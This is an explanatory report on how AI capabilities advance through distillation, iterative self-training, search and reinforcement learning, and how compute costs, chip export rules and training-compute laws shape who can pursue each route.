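A student can match its teacher on the training subject and get worse elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights to teach one with 8 billion on narrow sets of mathematics problems. On easier tests, the student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score. On harder ones, it scored 3.7% lower than before the training, even though the teacher was better than the student at these too. The student had already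 been through broad distillation, so it had many abilities that narrow training could damage.

Combining skills was harder still. A student that learned about code and long documents from separate teachers improved at both, but did no better than before on code spread across long documents. With a more capable teacher and broader training data, the losses on harder problems disappeared. A developer can therefore reduce brittleness somewhat, but it needs more varied problems to do so.

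In a loop with many rounds, checking the answers is the tightest limit. If no program can check them, the model has to grade its own answers, which helps only if it is better at identifying good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this difference. A model with 72 billion weights answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own grades raised that by less than one percentage point, because a model that lacks a fact can't identify the correct answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same filtering raised accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but three smaller models gained nothing.

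### How many rounds help?

In published experiments, models usually stop improving after two or three rounds of training on answers they have judged themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, models with 7 to 72 billion weights judged their own answers to school arithmetic problems, and the benefit of filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) trained chatbots on preferences derived from the model itself and reports a drop in quality at the third round.

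Better checking does not stop gains from shrinking in later rounds. *OptProver* (2026), which uses Lean as the verifier, made its largest gain at proving theorems in the first round and smaller gains after that. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite proofs, for example to make them shorter. Its results peaked in the second or third round and then levelled off or got worse.

One cause is that correct solutions to easy problems outnumber correct solutions to hard ones. If a model solves an easy problem in 60 of 64 attempts and a hard one only once, keeping every correct solution gives the next round of training 60 examples of something the model can already do and one of something it needs to learn. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested this over five rounds on medical exam questions. Results from two standard methods improved and then declined, while results from a method that collected more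 of the hard examples kept improving, though by less each round.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback mathematically. A better model gets more of its solutions accepted, which gives it more data for the next round, and this repeats until it stops improving. Under certain conditions, moving gradually from easy problems to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture.

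Whether the loop can move on to harder problems depends on how much learning to solve one level helps with the next. Suppose a model solves problems at four levels of difficulty once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, it solves nearly all the problems at the first level, 47% at the second, 6% at the third and 0.6% at the fourth. If each round of training makes success ten times as likely at every harder level, then after two rounds the model solves fourth-level problems once in 100 attempts, as often as it solved second-level problems at the start. If training helps only with levels the model has already mastered, the loop stalls.

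Distillation can make the higher levels harder to reach. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight student-teacher pairs. Pass@1 rose in all eight, but pass@1,024 fell in three of the four mathematics pairs. In one pair, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose by 7.8 points while pass@1,024 fell by 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems. The next round of search would need to find those rare solutions. But the loss is not inevitable, since the students kept their advantage at the largest number of attempts in coding and factual questions.

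### The AlphaGo Zero precedent

The best argument that gains could compound over repeated rounds comes from the board game Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with a network that estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which made its play much stronger. After the system had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had rated highest and the winners of the games. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated.

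Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which is more than 1,100 rounds at 25,000 games per round.

Even then, much of the gain depended on search. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by Toby Ord, gives the final system an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the usual Elo formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But 3,055 is roughly the level of a human professional, so training had moved much skill into the network.

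Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way. A reasoning model would work through problems at length, a new model would learn to reach the answers directly, and longer reasoning would then make that model stronger still. Each round could take much less time than a new pretraining run, so progress might be very fast. Ord also lists ways this process could fail: the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years.

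The case against is that Go has advantages that a task like writing a business plan lacks. The rules of Go determine the result of every game without error, and a program playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. No comparable rules determine whether a business plan is good, and a model that grades one can be fooled. The task also doesn't come with an endless supply of suitable problems.

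DeepSeek tried a similar search while developing R1. It split answers into parts, used a second model to judge unfinished solutions, and trained both models on the results. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, and limiting them left the search stuck on poor solutions. The judging model was also hard to train well enough for repeated rounds to keep bringing improvement. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler loop that checked only the final answers of complete attempts, but it cautions that the failed search doesn't rule out the approach.

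A student model can also surpass its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights outperformed its 8-billion-weight teacher on one type of logic puzzle.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics comes closest to Go because Lean can check every proof. In a training loop, one model could propose theorems and another could try to prove them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are connected well enough that each new proof brings others within reach. But in practice, models that propose theorems tend to drift towards artificially complicated ones of little importance, and Lean can't filter these out because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Chen and Li suggest rewarding variety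 in the proposed theorems, but choosing worthwhile problems remains harder to automate than checking proofs.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a single large search that cost an estimated $6.5 million. For such gains to compound, models would have to train on proofs like this one so that later proofs cost less. At the same price, 100,000 proofs of similar difficulty would cost $650 billion. A developer would have to train mostly on far easier theorems and the smaller results inside long proofs, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder theorems.

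Exponential growth is therefore more plausible in mathematics than in most other work, followed by programming where tests are thorough. Improvement in the small Lean experiments levelled off after a few rounds, but they used far less compute than a leading laboratory could and mostly drew on limited sets of problems. They are therefore poor evidence about a laboratory that can keep supplying harder theorems. Convincing evidence of compounding would be a series of models, each trained on the previous model's proofs, that needed fewer and fewer tokens to solve new problems of the same difficulty.

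## Who can afford progress by each route?

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, 2026). That is enough to rent about 1.5 million chips around the clock for the quarter at $3 an hour each. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

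Companies of this size can afford every route at once, while everyone else has to choose among the routes or wait for a larger company to pay for them first.

### The leading American laboratories

Anthropic spends more on compute for research and training than on compute for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The gap then widened. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers. These figures count experiments and final training runs together. For OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated that only a minority of research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, with most of the money going to finding out what works.

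Revenue from a large user base pays for that search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, up 144% from the previous quarter. That implies revenue of about $16 billion for the half-year, while the compute for serving customers cost less than $3 billion. Serving customers took less than 20 cents of each dollar of revenue in early 2026, down from 60 cents in 2025, and the rest could go towards research, staff and the cloud companies' share.

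A larger user base also lowers the fixed cost per user. A $1 billion training programme costs about $1.10 for each of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT every week at the end of 2025, but $100 per user for a company with ten million users.

The leading laboratories lack chips at a good price. In the third quarter, about $5 billion of Anthropic's compute came from short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts. Mostly for that reason, the ratio of its revenue to its compute bill fell from 2.08 to 1.72, according to Sacra. Such a shortage affects longer reasoning most, because every additional token a customer buys needs chip time that same day.

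Observers disagree about how long the money will last. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that Anthropic must meet these commitments even if its customers leave. A better rival could therefore do more damage to Anthropic than to a company that rents compute by the month.

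The supply of chips sets a later limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind may have had 1 to 2.5 million, and Anthropic and xAI had less than OpenAI. Together with Meta's laboratory, these companies probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow by taking a larger share. If the two had 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as manufacturers and builders add capacity.

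### Chinese laboratories and the price of catching up

Chinese companies have far less revenue to spread their costs over. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annual rates of AI revenue for eight companies, and the last column shows how long each would take to earn $1 billion at that rate.

| Company | AI revenue per year | Time to earn $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 6 days |
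| OpenAI | $40 billion | 9 days |
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | 3 months |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | 5 months |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 7 months |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | 1 year |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | 1 year |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 15 months |

ByteDance and Alibaba can also draw on their other businesses. The rest depend on investors and on keeping development cheap.

They can afford a single training run. At the chip speed and rental price assumed for synthetic data, pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take about nine million chip-hours and cost $27 million, or ten days of the company's revenue. It is harder to pay for the experiments before the run and for serving the model to many users afterwards. Releasing the weights reduces the cost of serving, because anyone with chips can then run the model at their own expense, but it also gives up much of the revenue that a closed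 model would earn.

Despite these handicaps, open-weight models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. On hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, did as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How much does distillation explain?

With distillation, a follower pays only for the answers of an American laboratory's model and for training on them. The laboratory has already paid for the failed experiments and the millions of rollouts behind the model. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges. Even if these were long agent sessions at $1 each, they would cost $16 million, less than Anthropic spends on compute in four hours.

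The best evidence that distillation matters comes from a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. Increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This fits DeepSeek's own finding that training a 32-billion-weight model to imitate R1's solutions worked much better than training it directly with RL.

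Good evidence also suggests that Chinese laboratories do much of the work themselves. R1-Zero learned to reason from RL alone, without worked examples. In the same month that GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. It would also be hard to produce a base model by distillation. Sixteen million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would contain 160 billion tokens, or half a percent of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Small amounts of distilled data can still have a large effect, though, since 800,000 samples from R1 were enough to greatly improve much smaller models.

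Both sides benefit from the answer they give. American companies gain support for tighter rules if copying explains the small gap, and Chinese companies gain customers and investors if engineering explains it. The reports of delays come from anonymous sources. Most plausibly, distillation helps a follower gain skills sooner once an American model has them, while the follower's own pretraining and RL determine how well it can learn them. A company that only copied would always lag by at least the time it takes to collect the answers and train on them, and it could not copy a model it had no access to, such as the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

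Laboratories have tried to make each exchange with their models less useful to rivals and harder to get. Since o1, OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival sees the answer and a summary but not the steps, which are the most valuable part for training. OpenAI and Anthropic also block suspicious accounts, but many Chinese developers have moved to Google's models, which suggests that such defences work well only if every company with a strong model adopts them.

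### What do chip limits stop first?

The US government has concentrated on hardware. About 72% of the AI compute that manufacturers have shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. China's share would be about two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using, and China's AI companies would have had to share it with other Chinese users.

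The 10% figure understates what Chinese companies could use, because they also rented chips abroad. Overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Smuggling may have added more. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 each, the difference would be 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Stewart notes that the mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

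A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented chips. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if that data centre provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

| Work | What 750 H100s can do |
|---|---|
| Pretraining V4-Pro | One run in 16 months |
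| RL on the scale of R1-Zero | One run in 6 days |
| RL with as many operations as V4-Pro's pretraining | One run in nearly 3 years |
| Rephrasing web pages with a small model | A trillion tokens in 40 hours |
| Answering questions with V4-Pro | 33 million short answers a day |

(The second row treats DeepSeek's H800 chips as equal to H100s. The third assumes that RL uses chips half as efficiently as pretraining does. The last assumes 2,000 tokens per answer and chips running at 10% of their peak speed, and ignores the work of looking back over earlier text.)

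The limit affects synthetic data generation least. A small model can do it, and each document is independent, so a developer could split the job among many data centres that each stay below the limit. Rollouts can be split the same way, though the trainers then have to send new weights to every site. Pretraining is much harder to divide because the chips constantly exchange updates. The limit therefore affects new base models and very large RL runs most.

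Z.ai's releases fit this pattern. It released an upgrade of an existing model, but its new model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly three trillion weights, was delayed. Z.ai had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The safeguards against distillation also contributed to the delay, so GLM-5.5 doesn't show the effect of either measure alone.

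Serving users becomes the tightest limit when a model is popular or works as an agent. A billion short answers a day would need about 23,000 H100s. If each task takes a million tokens, 750 chips can complete only about 66,000 tasks a day. A company with a fixed stock of chips then has to choose between serving its current customers and developing its next model. An American rival can avoid that choice by renting more chips.

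Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. Even if each release came as close to the frontier as before, the average age of Moonshot's newest model would rise from three months to six, adding three months to its average lag. Added to the lag of six or seven months that Epoch AI measured in hacking, this gives nine or ten months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months. The lag could grow further if less compute also made each release weaker, or shrink if Chinese chips improved.

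### Universities and small firms

A small laboratory can afford post-training if someone else has released a good base model. At a flat $3 per chip-hour, several of the experiments described earlier would cost less than a research grant.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with stored teacher probabilities, 8 billion weights | 30 | $90 |
| Qwen3's on-policy distillation, 8 billion weights | 1,800 | $5,400 |
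| Nvidia's prolonged RL, 1.5 billion weights | 16,000 | $48,000 |
| The full study by Khatri and colleagues of how RL scales | 400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Pretraining V4-Pro | 9 million | $27 million |

The first two rows leave out the cost of the teacher, and the last row leaves out the cost of the experiments that came before the run. Good RL tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so a thousand cost $200,000 to $2 million, more than one would expect from these small runs. This is why academic work relies so heavily on mathematics problems with known answers. A university can therefore study how RL works but can seldom show that its finding holds in a model a hundred times larger.

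Small firms face the same barrier, and some get around it by specialising. Cursor avoided the cost of pretraining from scratch by training its Composer 2 coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Building on such models makes American firms and universities partly dependent on Chinese releases. According to KIberblick, the chip rule could delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027, which would also delay everyone who builds on Moonshot's models.

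The rule could also help small buyers by lowering the price of renting chips. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% during 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. After the rule took effect, Asian data centres began to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer chip, fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, according to The Business Times. That is too short a time to show a trend, and other causes may have contributed.

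A small group can afford heavy use of inference only for rare and valuable questions. A university could pay for a day of intensive search on one theorem but not for the Navier–Stokes run, which would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. A laboratory that owns the model can afford more because it pays for the computation rather than the list price. If serving compute takes less than 20 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, its researchers can on average get five times as many tokens per dollar as its customers. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

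### Users with unequal budgets

For most of the past few years, everyone who subscribed to a chatbot got much the same answers. With inference-time scaling, users who spend more can get better answers from the same model. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens, $10 buys 200,000 tokens and $10,000 buys 200 million. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds ten points to the chance of success, the user who spends $10,000 is 30 points ahead.

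The advantage of paying for more thinking varies widely between subjects. In the AI Security Institute's tests, answers to medical questions stopped improving within the usual budget, so a rich patient would gain little by spending more. Agents that could test their own work, as in programming and hacking, kept improving far beyond that budget. Even for such tasks, many users don't need the best models. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-priced models give 90% of the capability of the leading ones at a sixth of the cost.

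Falling prices then make each result affordable to more people. If the cost of a given result falls 13-fold a year, a $6.5 million search costs $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. At the slower rate of fivefold a year, it still costs $260,000 after two years. Someone who wants a tax return checked or a textbook problem explained can wait for the price to fall, because buying earlier gives no lasting advantage.

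Waiting for prices to fall helps much less when people compete. The second person to prove a theorem gets no prize, and a company whose lawyers can afford a week of searching through documents may win the case before its opponent can afford the same. Cheaper tokens do not remove this advantage, because the richer side can also buy more of them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is plummeting but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising.

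Even if the best models became cheap, there might not be enough chips to run them for everyone. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models, or almost two billion on cheaper ones. That would be one agent for every 50 to 270 people in the world on leading models, or one for about every four people on cheaper ones. Nearly everyone could therefore get some help from an agent on a cheaper model, while companies and governments would probably take most of the agents that run on the strongest models.

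### Rules that count training compute

Under some laws, how closely a model is regulated depends on its training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$.

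DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how much depends on what the law counts. By the usual rule, its pretraining took

$$6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx9.7\times10^{24}$$

operations, or 3% less than the European threshold. In R1-Zero, RL added 3.75% to the compute used for pretraining. If V4-Pro's post-training added the same share, the total would come to $1.007\times10^{25}$ and the model would cross the line. The AI Act's explanatory text does include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total, and California's law names RL. On paper, two of the three routes therefore count, although a regulator may find it hard to check a developer's figures for them.

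Longer reasoning doesn't count toward training-compute thresholds, because it takes place after training and often at someone else's expense. In the MIRI study of these thresholds, using about fourteen times as many tokens on science questions made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. A model well below the European threshold could therefore perform like one at the threshold, at least on some tasks. Distillation has a similar effect, because a student model can acquire much of its teacher's skill in a field with a tiny fraction of the teacher's compute.

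Defenders of the thresholds reply that these are only a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, but can learn the model's abilities only by testing it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users. Reasoning at inference time can also substitute for training only up to a point, because weaker models generally stop improving at smaller token budgets. The most capable models will therefore probably still be those with the most training.

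Lawmakers can also base rules on the company or its chips. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold covers the leading laboratories whichever route they choose and leaves out universities. The new American export rule counts the chips that a data centre makes available to Chinese companies, so it applies equally to training and serving.

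Neither approach applies to a small buyer who has a capable open model. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. At $3 per chip per hour, $1,000 rents eight chips for less than two days.
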